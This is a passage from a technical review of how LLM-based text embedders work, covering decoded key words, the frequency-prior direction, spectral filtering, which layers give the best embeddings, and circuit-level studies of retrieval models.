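The order reverses, as it should, but nearly all the change is in the second column. The two sentences with opposite feelings stay almost as similar as before, even though they no longer share any of their top five tokens. The top few tokens evidently account for only a small part of the cosine similarity.

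Training data has a similar effect. In the SGPT model trained on sentence pairs, the embedding of "I dislike apples" decodes mostly to words for disliking, and its similarity to "I like apples" is 0.419. In the model trained for search, it decodes to a mixture of words for disliking and words for apples, and the similarity is 0.816. Both scores are reasonable, since the sentences express opposite opinions about the same thing.

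A retrieval test provides stronger evidence than single examples. Nie and colleagues kept only each document's top 1,000 to 3,000 token scores and matched them against the query's own tokens plus up to 100 decoded ones. This method achieved about 80% of the full embedding's performance on four datasets. Some of that performance comes from ordinary word matching. On scientific claims, LLM2Vec's decoded tokens score 0.669, barely above the keyword formula BM25 at 0.665, while the full embedding scores 0.789. But on finding counterarguments, the decoded tokens score 0.481 and BM25 scores 0.315.

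### The change in the first component

Why do the raw states decode to "and" and "the"? Nie and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the raw embeddings of their 10,000 texts. This finds perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. They then measured how far each embedder had moved the texts along each direction, where $h_i$ is a text's raw embedding and $\hat h_i$ its embedding from the embedder:

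$$v_j = \text{average over texts of } (\hat h_i - h_i)\cdot u_j$$

The change along the first direction is far greater than along any other, and in six of the eight embedders it is a large decrease. That direction also contributes much more to the scores of function words than to those of meaningful words.

They then tried to reproduce the effect by hand. They took a raw embedding and moved it along $u_1$ by about the average amount that the trained embedder had:

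$$h_i^{\text{adj}} = h_i + \lambda u_1, \qquad \lambda \approx v_1$$

The top tokens changed from function words to key words without any training. Nie and colleagues conclude that the raw embeddings were already aligned with the key words, but that the first component obscured them.

This strongly supports part of the view that the embedding is already there. The correction is a constant shift, which can't add information about a text, so the key words must already have scored well relative to their usual level. The measure $v_j$ averages over texts, so it shows no change along a direction if training moves half the texts one way and half equally far the other way. The result therefore establishes that the *average* change lies mostly along one direction, but not how much training rearranges individual texts. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting one component doesn't match the performance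 of existing embedding methods.

GritLM is the exception, as its first component rises slightly. Nie and colleagues suspect that training on both losses causes this, which is plausible, since GritLM still needs the component to generate text. But the choice of baseline could also explain the rise, because they compare GritLM with an instruction-tuned Mistral, whereas its developers started from the plain pretrained model. The underlying model may matter too, since LLaMA with the one-word prompt and no further training doesn't show the drop either, though OPT with the same prompt does. GritLM's embeddings still decode to key words and work very well, so an embedder doesn't have to shrink this component.

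### Filtering with the unembedding matrix

Wu and colleagues went after the same function words from the other end in June 2026. Their method, EmbedFilter, needs no texts to embed, only the unembedding matrix $W$ and a table of word frequencies. They first reconstruct an "average token", the hidden state that would make the model predict every token at its overall frequency $\hat p$ in a large corpus:

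$$\hat h = \log(\hat p)\, (W^\top)^{+}$$

The plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives the state whose scores come closest to the log frequencies. They then decompose $W$ into singular directions, delete these from $\hat h$ one at a time, and measure how much the scores of the 100 most common tokens change. Deleting directions with either the largest or the smallest singular values changes these scores the most. The same deletions have much less effect on the scores of rare or randomly chosen tokens.

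EmbedFilter therefore deletes both ends of the spectrum from every embedding and keeps the middle. The largest gain is for Qwen2.5-0.5B with Echo, the method that repeats the text. Its average on 49 MTEB datasets rises from 46.03 to 52.55, which Wu and colleagues report as a 14.1% gain. Bigger models mostly gain less, between 3% and 8%. Because the filter discards directions, each vector also needs fewer numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Echo scores 53.52 with all 4,096 numbers and 56.61 with the 512 that the strongest filter leaves.

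The gains are uneven across tasks. With the mildest filter on the same Llama model, retrieval rises from 30.1 to 39.2, while classification rises only from 68.8 to 69.8. We would expect this if the deleted directions had mainly been distorting the geometry of the embeddings.

Whether word frequency is the reason is less certain. Wu and colleagues compared several filters on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the one-word prompt, each leaving half the dimensions:

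| What the filter removes | Average | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 50.07 | 27.31 |
| a random half of the coordinates | 49.27 | 25.03 |
| the largest singular values | 47.53 | 22.89 |
| the smallest singular values | 53.19 | 33.17 |
| the middle | 47.13 | 22.47 |
| both ends (EmbedFilter) | 54.57 | 34.73 |
| whatever most affects common tokens | 54.19 | 34.68 |

Removing only the large end makes the embeddings worse, so most of the benefit seems to come from the small end. Wu and colleagues call the method in the last row the theoretical upper bound because it targets common tokens most directly, but it scores slightly below EmbedFilter, so something other than frequency may be helping. One possibility, which Wu and colleagues mention, is that embeddings spread more evenly over the middle directions. Whitening, an older method that evens out the spread using a sample of texts, reaches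 53.04 without using the vocabulary.

### Two decompositions with different directions

The two papers decompose different matrices, so Nie and colleagues' first component is not one end of Wu and colleagues' spectrum. Nie and colleagues decompose a table of text embeddings. Their first direction is the one along which those embeddings have the most length, so it depends on the texts and on the pooling. Wu and colleagues decompose the unembedding matrix, where the first direction is the one that affects token scores most and depends only on the weights.

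In the toy model from the first section, the unembedding matrix has singular values of 6, 6 and 1, and the smallest belongs to the first axis. The largest component of the three hidden states lies almost along that axis, so the top direction of the hidden states is close to the bottom direction of the unembedding matrix. A state can therefore have a very large component that the unembedding matrix hardly amplifies, and that component will dominate cosine similarities while having little effect on the scores.

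If real models resemble the toy model, this would explain why deleting the small end helps so much. A simple check would be to measure the angle between Nie and colleagues' $u_1$ and each of Wu and colleagues' directions in the same model, but neither paper reports this measurement.

### Training an embedder to predict key words

If good embeddings decode to key words, training a model to produce key words might yield good embeddings. *Text2Token* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a loss that never compares one embedding with another. The model embeds a text, the frozen unembedding matrix decodes the embedding into token probabilities, and training pulls those probabilities towards a target list.

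The target comes in two stages. For the first 500 steps it consists of the text's own nouns, proper nouns and adjectives, with more weight on words that few other texts contain. For the next 200 steps it comes from the untrained generator. If $Q(w)$ is the probability it gives token $w$ for this text and $\bar Q(w)$ is the average over many texts, the token's score is

$$\frac{Q(w)}{Q(w) + \bar Q(w)}$$

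Suppose "the" has a probability of 12% both for this text and on average across the collection, while "cat" has 2% for this text and 0.1% on average. Then "the" scores 0.5 and "cat" scores 0.95. The target therefore compares each text with the rest of the collection, even though no term in the loss compares two texts.

On MTEB(eng, v2), the best version for Llama 3 8B scores 55.3, against 53.3 for the unsupervised LLM2Vec. With Mistral 7B, the scores are 55.1 and 53.9. The lead is much larger in retrieval, at 41.6 against 22.4 with Llama, but LLM2Vec scores higher on similarity. An older objective that weights every token equally scores 40.2 with Llama, which suggests that giving common words less weight matters a great deal.

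The comparison makes Text2Token look somewhat better than it is. An and colleagues tried four combinations of mask and pooling, and the best one differs between the two backbones. The causal version that did best with Llama scores 53.2 with Mistral, slightly below LLM2Vec. The best versions also read the embedding from the end of a one-word prompt, which already produces good embeddings without training. Averaging the states instead did much worse (at best 45.7 with Llama). An untrained one-word prompt would have been a useful baseline. Still, 700 training steps on unlabelled text produced a competitive embedder, and its average shift along the principal components resembles LLM2Vec's. This suggests that decoding to key words is more than a by-product of contrastive training.

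### What a decoded word can establish

It is easy to read too much into a list of decoded words. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) examines this problem in ordinary generators. After "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", the middle layers of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, decode to much the same words, such as "not" and "more". Tuomi subtracts one state from the other before decoding, which cancels what they share. The difference decodes to "delicious" and "flavor" in one direction and "grooming" in the other.

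The average state over 100 ordinary sentences decodes to articles and punctuation, which is independent evidence that the shared part of a generator's states is weighted toward common words. Subtracting this average from the states for "My grandmother said that the hot dog was" makes "delicious" and "cooked" more prominent when the later layers are decoded. Nie and colleagues' correction changes an embedding in much the same way.

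But the decoded words can change with a model's random starting weights. Tuomi read the same four contrasts in five copies of a small Pythia model that differed only in those weights. The top ten tokens barely overlapped between copies (0.08, where 1 means identical lists), although the intended distinction appeared in every copy. The absence of a word from the top of the list is also weak evidence that the state lacks the concept. In a Qwen model, no food word ranked near the top at "dog" in "hot dog", yet a probe classified the state there as food with near certainty. And because the logit lens uses dot products, a token whose row in the unembedding matrix has a large norm can top the list without being closely aligned with the state.

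A readable component also may not affect the model's output. The difference between the hot-dog and cold-dog states has a clear temperature component, which decodes to words such as "steam" and "boiling". When Tuomi added that component alone to the cold-dog state, the model was no more likely to continue with food. Adding edibility and removing "petness" together produced almost the whole effect. Intervening was the only way to find out which components affected the output. For embeddings, the equivalent would be to remove a decoded component and see whether the rankings change. EmbedFilter does something similar, but removes half the space at once.

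Nie and colleagues didn't find the effect in many embedders with fewer than a billion parameters, including SimCSE, Contriever and E5, though they cite earlier work that found it in three BERT-type retrievers. Their two possible explanations are that small models change more during training and that BERT-type models have an extra small network between the final state and the token scores. The second seems more likely.

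Qwen2.5-0.5B is a small causal generator without that extra network, and its raw embeddings decode to key words after Wu and colleagues filter them. The question remains open because this result comes from filtering a generator's embeddings, not from a model trained as an embedder.

### Where the shared direction comes from

The best explanation so far is that a generator has to store word frequencies somewhere. "The" is a reasonable guess in almost any context, and a model with no information about the text should predict each word according to how common it is. Older models could store these frequencies in a bias, a fixed number added to each token's score. Most current generators have no such bias, but a constant vector shared by all the hidden states would have the same effect.

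The next-token loss pushes in this direction from the first step. At the start of training, all $V$ tokens have probability of about $1/V$, and the hidden states don't yet predict anything. If token $y$ has frequency $f_y$ and the average state is $\bar h$, then the average update to the token's row is

$$\Delta u_y \propto \left(f_y - \frac{1}{V}\right)\bar h$$

Rows of common tokens move towards the average hidden state, while rows of rare tokens move away from it. All hidden states also get a push towards the common tokens. This simplified account predicts a frequency gradient that appears early and points along a direction all texts share.

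Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found such a gradient in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They fitted a single direction $d$ whose token scores match the log frequencies as closely as possible, and it accounts for 75% to 92% of their variance. In Pythia, the direction is absent at the start of training and mostly in place within a few hundred steps. They then split each final state into a part along $d$ and a perpendicular remainder, $h = \lambda d + h_{\text{context}}$, which gives

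$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(y)^{\lambda} \times \exp(h_{\text{context}} \cdot u_y)$$

Word frequencies count in full when $\lambda = 1$ and not at all when $\lambda = 0$. On Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ starts high and falls as the model processes more text. It stays high if the words are in random order, and jumps back up if the passage switches to another article. Raising $\lambda$ by hand moves the prediction towards the word frequencies, while changes of the same size in random directions have almost no effect. Unlike the decoded lists, this intervention provides causal evidence, but only about prediction.

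Another explanation of anisotropy is the 2024 argument that self-attention itself produces the narrow cone, which would apply even to a network that predicts no words. The two explanations could both be true if attention creates a shared direction and the model learns to use it under the next-token loss.

### Whether the prior harms comparison

A frequency prior doesn't help tell what a text is about, so the component that helps prediction may also be the one that distorts cosine similarities. The closest thing to a direct demonstration comes from comparing two experiments. In one, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) deleted the smallest singular directions from ten generators' unembedding matrices. In every model, this raised next-token loss more than deleting random directions did. This is because likely candidates,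 such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", differ a lot along those directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies along them. Much of this applies to common tokens in general.

Deleting the directions at the small end thus hurts prediction, but in Wu and colleagues' test it helps embeddings. A generator has to choose between "the" and "a", a distinction that doesn't matter for search. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Xu deleted at most 20% of the directions, Wu and colleagues removed half, and the two prepared the matrix differently.

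A shared component isn't harmful just because it is large. Suppose every state is $c + r_i$, with the same $c$ for all texts and remainders $r_i$ that are perpendicular to $c$ and equally long. All the states then have the same length, and

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2 + r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

ranks texts exactly as the remainders alone would. The cosines all crowd towards 1, but their order is right. Trouble starts when the shared component is stronger in some texts than in others. If the second pet text in the toy model had the state (2, 2, 0), its cosine with the first, (10, 2, 0), would be 0.83, and the finance text at (10, 0, 2) would beat it with 0.96, simply because it has as much of the shared component.

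The frequency prior does vary in this way, since $\lambda$ depends on how informative the context is. Two vague or very short texts could look alike because the model's next-token predictions are equally uncertain for both. This would also explain how GritLM could keep the component for generation and still embed well if its embedding mode held the component's strength roughly constant across texts, though nobody has measured whether it does.

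Two facts suggest that frequency doesn't fully explain why generators' raw states make poor embeddings. First, large generators have this problem too, even though $\lambda$ late in a passage drops from about 0.86 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.17 for the 8-billion one, and is slightly negative at 70 billion. This isn't decisive, because $\lambda$ measures the prior's weight in the prediction, while cosine similarity depends on the prior's share of the state's length, which can be quite different. Second, Liu, Arora and colleagues need just one direction to capture the prior, while EmbedFilter removes at least half of the directions.

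That difference suggests an experiment that takes little compute. One would delete only the generator's frequency direction from the embeddings, then compare the retrieval scores with those after deleting Nie and colleagues' first component, a random direction, or both ends of the spectrum. If deleting the frequency direction gave most of EmbedFilter's gain, the prior would be the main cause of the bad geometry. If deleting the first component helped and deleting the frequency direction didn't, the function words in the decoded lists would be a result of the bad geometry, not its cause.

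## At which layers the two uses diverge

A generator needs word frequencies only when it predicts, so the last layers may add the word-frequency component that distorts cosine comparisons. In that case, the middle layers would hold a general representation of the text, and the last layers would turn it into a prediction. A model used for both embedding and generation would then need to treat the two differently only near the end.

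### Better embeddings from the middle

The best-known support for this idea comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested the states after each layer as embeddings on 32 MTEB tasks. Its models included the causal generators Pythia and Llama 3, the bidirectional BERT, and Mamba, a generator that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. On nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

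The best of several dozen layers, chosen after seeing the scores, will nearly always beat one fixed layer. Choosing the layer this way might explain a gain of 2%, but it can't explain one of 16%. The results also depend on the tasks, which cover classification, clustering, sentence similarity, reranking and pair classification, but not retrieval from a large collection, where the raw states of generators do worst.

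An earlier study, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), found a gain of at least 2% in three models, including the unsupervised LLM2Vec. The LLM2Vec result doesn't fit the simple account well, because that model is trained to embed from its last layer. However, its masked-word training stage may have kept that layer partly suited to prediction.

The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the multilingual models it covers. Correlations across languages rise until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then fall, as we would expect if the last layers prepare words in one particular language.

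Skean and colleagues think middle layers outperform the last layer because the model is trained to predict the next piece of its input. Four image models trained in other ways improve up to the last layer, while AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, peaks in the middle. BERT doesn't fit this explanation, because its middle layers also outperform its last, even though it learns by filling in blanks.

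### Measuring a layer without a task

*Layer by Layer* also proposes seven measures of a layer's quality that need no labelled data. One of them, prompt entropy, measures how widely the token states of a single text spread out. Put the states in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. Then

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

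Each $p_i$ is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along one direction. For example, a text of two tokens with states (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2) has eigenvalues 204 and 4, shares 0.98 and 0.02, and an entropy of 0.095. Since $e^{0.095}$ is 1.1, the tokens effectively occupy 1.1 directions. If we delete the first number from both states, the eigenvalues become 4 and 4, the entropy rises to 0.69, and the tokens occupy two directions.

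In Pythia, prompt entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT it stays high throughout. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as compression, in which the model filters out noise and keeps the important information. The two-token example suggests that the dip could instead come from a large component shared by all the tokens, which lowers the entropy without removing any information.

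Prompt entropy is also a poor guide to embedding quality. The unsupervised LLM2Vec has higher prompt entropy than the Llama 3 model it came from, and the supervised one has lower, though both training procedures improve the embeddings. The seven measures correlate strongly with task scores across the layers of a small Pythia model, but any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate, even if neither explains the other.

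### Intrinsic dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured how many independent features it takes to describe the states in a small neighbourhood. This number is the intrinsic dimension $d$. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, so the distances from a point to its $k$-th and $2k$-th nearest neighbours satisfy

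$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

A typical ratio of 1.41 means two dimensions, and 1.035 means about twenty.

The team applied a refined version of this estimate to the last token of thousands of short passages in five generators, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state. The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. It peaked between layers 6 and 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT. The peak shrank when the words were shuffled and was absent in untrained models.

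Probes for word order and for whether a sentence makes sense reached roughly their highest accuracy during the peak, as did classifiers for sentiment and toxicity. Accuracy then stayed high through the remaining layers, which suggests that the last layers keep this information. They may give it a worse geometry, as in the toy example where a change of scale ruined the cosines. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Skean and colleagues also found gains on classification, where a trained classifier can correct for scale.

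Unlike the other probes, the one that detects whether a particular word occurs in the text performed worse in the early layers and tended to recover after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete words again as it prepares its output.

Entropy dips in the middle layers while intrinsic dimension peaks there, and both findings can be true of the same layer. Prompt entropy compares the tokens of one text, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of different texts. Their estimate also depends only on distances, so adding the same constant to every vector doesn't change it but can push entropy close to zero.

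### Retrieval after six layers

*URaG* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a model that answers questions about long documents from images of their pages. The generator's first six layers process the question and all the pages. A small module then projects each hidden state to 512 numbers and scores every page against the question, using the same late interaction as Hydra. The model keeps only the five highest-scoring pages, and the deeper layers generate the answer from them.

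The team tried the module at four depths in the 3-billion-parameter version, which has 36 layers. These are the results, in percent, on SlideVQA, a set of questions about 20-page slide decks:

| Module after layer | Right page ranked first | Right page in top five | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0 | 98.4 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 92.1 | 98.9 | 63.8 |
| 12 | 93.1 | 99.2 | 62.9 |
| 18 | 93.5 | 99.2 | 62.3 |

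Retrieval improves a little with depth, but most of the ability is there very early. These versions all include a LoRA adapter on the backbone. With the backbone frozen and only the 2.5-million-parameter module trained, the right page was still in the top five 98.8% of the time. Finding a page in the top five of 20 is fairly easy, and BM25 does it 91.1% of the time using the extracted text. On a harder benchmark, whose documents average 47.5 pages, the frozen version reached 84.0% and BM25 47.6%. A generator's early states therefore contain much of the information needed for this kind of retrieval.

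Dropping pages early also saves computation. With the 7-billion-parameter version, Shi and colleagues report 44% fewer operations for 20 pages and 56% fewer for 100.

However, URaG only chooses among pages already in the prompt. Under a causal mask, a page's states depend on the pages before it, so they can't serve as a reusable index of separate documents. Georgiou similarly notes that Hydra's retriever works on its own, while URaG's is part of the generation pass. URaG also keeps one vector per token, so its results don't show that layer 6 would yield a good single embedding.

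### Embedders without their last layers

If the last layers mainly serve prediction, an embedder should not need them. Thennal, Fischer and Biemann (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, removed the last layers of four generators, then trained the rest with a contrastive loss and a LoRA adapter for 1,000 steps. Removing up to 30% of the layers made almost no difference. Removing 80% lowered the best model's average on 15 MTEB tasks from 64.9 to 59.8.

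To decide where to cut the models, Thennal and colleagues measured the contrastive loss at every layer before any training. In all four models, the loss fell until somewhere between layers 5 and 10, rose to a peak around layer 15, fell until layers 22 to 25, and rose at the end. These models have 28 to 32 layers, so the loss was near a peak at the halfway point, where Skean and colleagues often found the best embeddings. In both studies the last layers were worse than some earlier ones, but the best layers differed. This may be because Thennal and colleagues used mostly search data and a weighted mean of the states.

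Their pruning result also depends on the training that followed. It shows that a model can learn to embed with 70% of its layers, but not that the generator already had a finished embedding at that depth. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, skipped layers without retraining in five models, four of which were already trained as embedders. They always kept the first three and last three layers. Skipping the deepest 10% of the others lowered scores by 11.8% on average, while skipping the same number at random lowered them by 4.1%. A few very large drops inflate these averages, but the median drop was also larger for the deepest layers (5.5%) than for random ones (2.9%). Late layers are easy to remove before contrastive training and harder to remove afterwards, presumably because training involves them in producing the embedding.

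The same study tracked 25 embedders and 6 plain generators layer by layer. It found the directions that account for most of the variation between texts at each layer, then located where the path of those directions through the layers bends most sharply. The bend came 56% of the way through bidirectional encoders, 78% through plain generators and 89% through embedders built from generators, so this last group still reorganizes its states very late.

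However, the late change may be mostly a rotation. In both the generators and the embedders built from them, a text's nearest neighbours, which retrieval depends on, changed less from layer to layer in the last third of the network than in the first. The comparison also uses different models rather than the same model before and after contrastive training.

### Dates and places in the late layers

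*Axis-LoRA* (2026) seems to point the other way. In it, Kim, Park and colleagues studied search through a person's own records, where many texts share a topic but differ in a date, place, person or event. They changed one such detail at a time and measured how far the embedding moved in two small BERT-style embedders and one built from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator.

Changing a memory's date shifted its embedding by only 1% to 3% of the average distance between two memories, and changing its place shifted it by only 9% to 13%. When a query gave only a date, the right memory was among the top ten results 4% to 7% of the time. A small network trained on top of the frozen embeddings raised this to 15% to 18%, so the embeddings retained some information about dates, but not in a form that was easy to use.

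To find where the models respond to these details, the team compared the output of each attention head, pooled over the text, for a memory $M$ and a copy $M'$ with one token changed:

$$\text{response} = \frac{\lVert a(M) - a(M') \rVert}{\lVert a(M) \rVert}$$

In all three models and for all four kinds of detail, the strongest responses were in the late layers. Kim and colleagues therefore added a LoRA adapter for each kind of detail, only in the last 20% of layers. A small gate sets each adapter's weight based on the query. This method raised the share of relevant memories found in the top ten by an average of 1.3 to 1.6 points.

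Late responses are partly expected from how attention works, because the changed token starts at one position and influences the others only as attention spreads its information. The Qwen embedder pools the last token, which starts with no information about the date and can pick it up over many layers. Later heads could therefore respond more strongly even if the late layers did no special processing of dates. The responses are also spread across many heads. Half the total response to a date came from 32% to 42% of the heads, compared with the 50% expected if all heads responded equally.

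These results conflict less with *Layer by Layer* than they first appear to. Kim and colleagues studied finished embedders, whose late layers no longer have to predict words, whereas Skean and colleagues mostly studied generators. The two teams also asked different questions. A layer can respond strongly to a change of date and still be a mediocre embedding overall, or separate sports from politics very well without responding to dates.

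Cheng and colleagues' word probe suggests a way to reconcile the findings. Particular words are hard to recover from the middle layers and easier to recover from later ones. An embedding taken from a middle layer might therefore capture that two notes are both about conferences but not which one took place in June. A direct test would be to score every layer of a generator, and of an embedder built from it, on Kim and colleagues' date and place queries.

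### What a score for each layer can establish

Most of this evidence comes from probes and similar scores, which can be high for uninteresting reasons. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict human ratings of words from BERT's input vectors. On one set of ratings, the predictions correlated with the real values at 0.74. When they shuffled the ratings, the correlation was still 0.30, compared with 0.01 for random numbers. They describe the shuffled scores as nearly as high as the originals, which overstates the result. Still, 0.30 for meaningless targets is high enough that a probe's score means little without such a baseline.

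Comparisons between layers are somewhat safer, because every layer is tested on the same dataset with the same probe. But the choice between averaging the states across tokens and taking the last token's state can change which layer scores best. Software libraries also commonly return the last layer's states with the model's final rescaling applied and the other layers' states without it. The rescaling multiplies each number in a state by its own learned factor, which changes the cosines and could explain some of the last layer's apparent decline.

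The best vector may draw on several layers. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) pools attention's value vectors across both tokens and layers. Compared with averaging the last hidden states of Llama 2 7B, using the same fine-tuning method, this mainly helped tasks that need fine-grained matching and slightly hurt clustering and classification. The best vector, like the best layer, therefore depends on the task.

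Probes can't show what the model uses, and how much each layer changes in training is also a poor guide. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four generators on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. How much a layer changed was largely unrelated to how many of its components mattered for the answers.

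### A shared trunk or separate layers throughout

The closest parallel to replacing the unembedding matrix with pooling comes from robot control. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two versions of OpenVLA, a language model adapted to move a robot arm. One outputs movements as tokens and the other as continuous numbers. On the same images, their internal states were similar in the early and middle layers and diverged in the final third. Changing the output format affected the late layers more than training on a different set of tasks did. However, the comparison uses cosines between average activations, and a large shared component could keep those close to 1 even if the states for individual images differed a lot.

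The evidence supports a shared trunk for embeddings that mainly need to capture a text's subject. Generators' last layers make worse embeddings than earlier ones, retrieval can work with embeddings from a frozen generator's sixth layer, and an embedder can lose 30% of its layers before training and still perform almost as well. The case for sharing is weaker for embeddings that must preserve names and dates.

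Most existing dual-use models, including Hydra, GritLM and SGPT, change the computation in the early layers as well as the late ones when they switch between embedding and generation. Their success doesn't show that the early layers have to differ, because these designs let every layer change.

Axis-LoRA shares its early layers across several outputs, although all of them are embeddings. Its adapters leave the first 80% of the layers unchanged, so a program could compute that part once and reuse it. The original embedding and the four adapted ones would then take about 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 passes through the model instead of 5.

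The same approach could directly test where embedding and generation diverge. One could train retrieval adapters that start after different layers $k$, keeping the causal mask in every case. If retrieval stayed as good when the adapter started after layer 24 of 32, the two uses could share three-quarters of the network. After embedding a text, the program could reuse the first 24 layers' results and rerun only the last 8 to generate from it. If quality fell as soon as the adapter skipped the first few layers, the embedding would depend on changes throughout the network. The test should include queries about dates and names as well as topics, since a few adapted layers can't restore details that the shared layers have already lost.

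## Whether the two uses share the same circuits

Embedding and generation can use the same layer but depend on different attention heads within it. To find out whether they share circuits, researchers need to intervene on individual components, and no published study seems to have done this for both uses in the same model. The available evidence comes from interventions on retrieval models and from comparisons of generators before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

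LLM2Vec-Gen and ULME add their tokens after the text, so the text's own states are the same for both uses. But the embedding might draw mainly on some attention heads and the answer on others, in which case one pass would carry out two fairly separate computations.

### Removing parts of an embedder

The closest study to a direct comparison is a pruning study. In *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, Lei, He and colleagues (2025) removed attention or feed-forward parts from E5-Mistral, an embedder built from Mistral 7B. They chose the parts that changed the direction of the hidden states least. They also pruned the original Mistral and then trained the remaining model for search. The scores are averages over 13 search datasets, where 100 is a perfect ranking.

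| Parts removed | E5-Mistral, not retrained | Mistral 7B, trained after removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 16 attention | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 8 feed-forward | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 feed-forward | 24.7 | 55.3 |

Earlier pruning studies had found the opposite for generators, which lose little performance when many attention parts are removed but need their feed-forward parts. Lei and colleagues' explanation is that a generator can often predict the next token from nearby words, while an embedding has to collect information from the whole text. This is especially clear with last-token pooling, where the end marker would have the same state for every text if the model had no attention.

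The contrast suggests that the two uses rely on different parts of the network, but the generation results come from other studies, which used models with different weights. The last column also weakens this inference. A Mistral model with 16 attention parts removed before training scores only 2.4 points below the full model, so embedding as a task doesn't need those parts, even though E5-Mistral came to rely on them during its own training. A fairer test would remove the same parts from a jointly trained model such as GritLM and measure both embedding and generation.

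### Heads that count repeated words

Activation patching usually measures how much replacing an activation changes a token's score. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) adapts the method to embeddings by measuring the change in similarity between a query and a document instead.

For the query "average snowfall nyc", researchers added "snowfall" to the end of a document in one run and the filler word "a" in another. The "snowfall" version scored higher because it repeated a query word. They then reran the filler version, replacing one attention head's output with its output from the "snowfall" run, and measured how much of the score difference this restored.

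The model was TAS-B, a small BERT-type embedder with 72 heads. Four heads, one in each of the first four layers, together restored more than the whole difference. In the two earliest of these heads, the added word attends mainly to its earlier occurrences. Researchers have found such "duplicate token heads" in generators too, so at least one type of component is useful for both embedding and generation. This does not show whether the same individual heads would do both jobs in one model.

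The result also depends on the test setup. The four heads had almost no effect on the least relevant documents, and no head stood out when Chen and colleagues deleted a query word instead of adding one. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results in general vary with the choice of inputs, the size of the patched component and the measure of success. Still, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, reproduced the main findings and extended the method to Spanish and Chinese. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) found a group of heads for another rule of relevance.

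A generator may not behave like these BERT-type models after training. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (Yao, Wang and Zuccon, 2025) estimated how many feed-forward neurons contribute strongly to the embedding. Retrieval training raised the number by 32% to 41% in the middle sublayers of DPR, a BERT-based retriever, but lowered it in RepLlama, which started from Llama 2 7B. The number also fell in Contriever, which is based on BERT but averages its hidden states, so pooling seems to matter as well as the backbone. Yao and colleagues caution that this method of attributing outputs to neurons may be unreliable for retrieval.

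### A relevance circuit built from word matches

The most complete circuit comes from a reranker, which reads the query and document together. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) traces the route through the network using path patching, which changes the signal from one component to another while holding the other components fixed. Ordinary patching instead measures a component's total effect.

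The route has three stages. Thirteen "matching heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend from query words to identical or similar words in the document. Two later heads spread the information about rare query words to the rest of the query. Four heads near the end combine the matches into a score. When Lu and colleagues replaced the matching heads' outputs with their averages, the mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to -4.4.

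The model weights each match by how rare the word is, much as BM25 does. Rarity is encoded in the embedding matrix, along the direction with the largest singular value, and changing a word's value along that direction changes how much its matches count. A simple formula that combines this value with the matching heads' attention had a median correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25.

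Generators also represent word frequency along a single direction, which they use as a prior for the next word. An embedder made from a generator might reuse that direction to weight words. This is speculative, but if it's true, word frequency does more than get in the way of embeddings. The matching heads can't work the same way in an embedder, because it processes the query and the document separately.

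### Judging relevance in a generator

A generator can also judge relevance by answering "yes" or "no". Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with no further training. They ran the model on a query with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then patched activations from the first run into the second. For the logit difference $D$ between "yes" and "no", the effect of a patch is

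$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

An effect of 1 means the patch fully restores the "yes". The important activations were at the document and query in early layers, at the instruction in middle layers, and at the last position from about layer 15 on.

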